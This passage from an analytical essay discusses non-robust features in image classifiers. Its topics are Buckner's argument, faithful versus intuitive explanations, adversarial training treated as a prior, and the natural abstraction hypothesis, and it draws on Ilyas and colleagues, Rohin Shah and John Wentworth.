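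Goh described two kinds of useful, non-robust features: sums of many weak directions, and mixtures of a useful direction with a useless, fragile one. Buckner would discard the mixtures, because the useful part alone always does better, but might keep the sums. However, Buckner mistakenly describes the sums as robust. In the invented task, a small attack reverses the sum almost every time, so the kind of feature that seems worth keeping also makes networks fragile.

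Sociologists have no fully trustworthy method, so they triangulate, giving more credit to a finding if several different methods produce it. Adversarial examples transferred across five architectures, which is some evidence of this sort, but all five were convolutional networks that learned from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that non-robust features lost most of their usefulness when networks learned without labels. By Buckner's test, this counts against those features, though only weakly where the learning method reconstructs pixels. Buckner anticipated the difficulty that researchers must know which choices matter before they can vary the right ones.

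A drug that prevents a migraine aura changes nothing in the forest the patient is looking at, which shows that the aura isn't part of the forest. Editing a photograph isn't an equivalent test, because painting out a dog's ears changes nothing about the dog, even though the ears are real. To test whether an invisible pattern in a photograph belongs to the animal, one would have to change the scene, for example by putting a different animal in front of the same camera in the same light, and check whether the pattern changes. The relabelled-image experiments edited pixels, so they can't show whether it does.

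Buckner illustrates the stakes mainly with protein folding. In its first entry in a prediction competition, the AlphaFold system beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that such success may depend on "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these resemble non-robust features because both are predictive, widely distributed and hard for people to grasp. If scientists could use a fingerprint to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint isn't just an artefact.

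### Explanations that are both clear and faithful

The fourth step of the argument matters most in practice. It rests on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that a cleaned-up picture hides some of the patterns a network relies on. They concluded that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the network is trained differently.

Suppose that, in the invented task, a tool explains each of the most accurate classifier's answers by the sign of the strong feature $x_1$ alone. That sign agrees with the classifier's answer about 95% of the time, so the explanation would look excellent. But it would nearly always give the wrong reason, because the average of the weak features outweighs $x_1$ in almost every case.

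But the same task has an explanation that is faithful and easy to follow, namely that the average of 10,000 weak readings was positive. So the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues holds for explanations that work by showing people something they recognise, but it doesn't rule out explanations in words or mathematics. Buckner doubts that these would ever produce the feeling of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to an explanation. Others also value accuracy, precision and fit with the rest of a theory, all of which an explanation can have without that feeling.

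Some AI safety researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion than Ilyas and colleagues did. They argue that people may never fully understand an ordinary network through intuitive features, so it would be better to train networks to be interpretable from the start than to reverse-engineer ordinary ones. One reason they give is that techniques for making networks more robust often make them more interpretable, and vice versa.

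This link is real, but its cause is unclear. Perhaps the fragile features and the unintelligible ones are mostly the same, so removing one kind removes the other. Or both improvements may be side effects of regularisation, which means any constraint that keeps a network simpler or smoother. The researchers' further claim of a fairly fundamental trade-off between performance and interpretability now looks weaker, because training on more data has recovered most of the accuracy lost to robustness on CIFAR-10.

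Robust networks seem easier to decompose, judging by how well Gorton and Lewis's 2025 sparse autoencoders reconstructed their activations. It is still unclear whether the parts of an ordinary network are foreign to people or just crowded together. Better tools could separate crowded parts without retraining the network, in which case the fourth step would fail. If the parts are foreign, the tools should find directions that predict labels well but that nobody can name. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the directions themselves and checking the unnamed ones against new photographs, because both cases are compatible with a few directions reconstructing the activations accurately.

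### What adversarial training adds

If networks lack human concepts, adversarial training might supply them. Ilyas and colleagues suggested viewing it as a prior, a preference for some features over others that a person builds into training. Training against an ℓ2 attacker disfavors features that react strongly to input changes of small ℓ2 length, and the attacker's budget sets how much this preference counts against the evidence in the data.

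This prior contains very little, since even a classifier that called everything a dog would satisfy it.

Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, reviewed the first experiments on robust representations. He noted that the training ensures that a small change in pixels makes only a small change in the representation. The experiments suggested that the converse also holds, though the training does not require it, so that two images with similar representations also look similar to people. He had not expected this, because a feature could have responded to two or more unrelated groups of images. He was less convinced that the features meant the same things as human concepts. The researchers had reported that increasing a "stripes" feature put stripes on the animal and not on its surroundings, but when he tried their interactive demonstration, much of the background became striped too.

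Later experiments support his caution and weaken even the part he accepted. People find metamers from the late layers of robust networks harder to recognise than photographs, so images with nearly the same representation can look quite different. On controversial images, which two robust classifiers label differently, neither classifier reliably matches people's judgments. A network that no longer relies on patterns fragile to one kind of change may also still rely on patterns fragile to another, as the loss of accuracy in fog suggests.

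Adversarial training adds one human invariance, and a surprising number of other human-like properties seem to come with it. Srinivas and colleagues probably have the best available explanation, which is that robust training first removes responses that don't help to separate the classes. If that is right, whatever makes a robust network's dogs look like dogs was already in the photographs and labels, and adversarial training removes much of what else the network would respond to rather than teaching it what a dog is.

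### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is almost the opposite of the argument for foreign concepts. It holds that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at similar concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. Most of the fine detail of an object has no effect on anything far away. For example, one can predict a planet's path by treating its star as a single point with a mass. A brain or network that makes good predictions should therefore learn such summaries.

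Some have cited the texture experiments of Geirhos and colleagues as evidence against the hypothesis, since classifiers trained on the same kinds of objects that people see seemed to rely more on texture than on shape. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people learn from moving scenes rather than isolated snapshots, and that the design of convolutional networks favours repeating patterns. They add that small models may lack the capacity for human concepts and learn confused ones instead, which would disappear in larger models.

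The first reply has some support, because networks trained on images that imitate a child's visual development classified images by shape much more often than ordinary networks. Burgert and colleagues have also weakened the evidence against the hypothesis by arguing that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

Non-robust features seem harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, though perhaps not impossible. A pattern one or two brightness steps deep disappears with a little blur or distance, so it doesn't help predict anything beyond the photograph. But training a classifier only to label sharp, still photographs from one source doesn't discourage it from using such patterns. Its reliance on them is therefore evidence about systems with that narrow goal. A system that had to predict what the frog would do next would gain much less from them.

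The hypothesis also allows networks to learn concepts that people don't yet have. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would quickly acquire one in a snowy place. Wentworth expects that people could learn to use most of AI systems' unfamiliar concepts, until the systems become large enough to use concepts that cannot fit in a human brain. On that view, the important distinction is between concepts that people lack and concepts that they couldn't acquire. The experiments on image classifiers have shown only that people don't see certain patterns, and nobody has tried very hard to teach people to see them.
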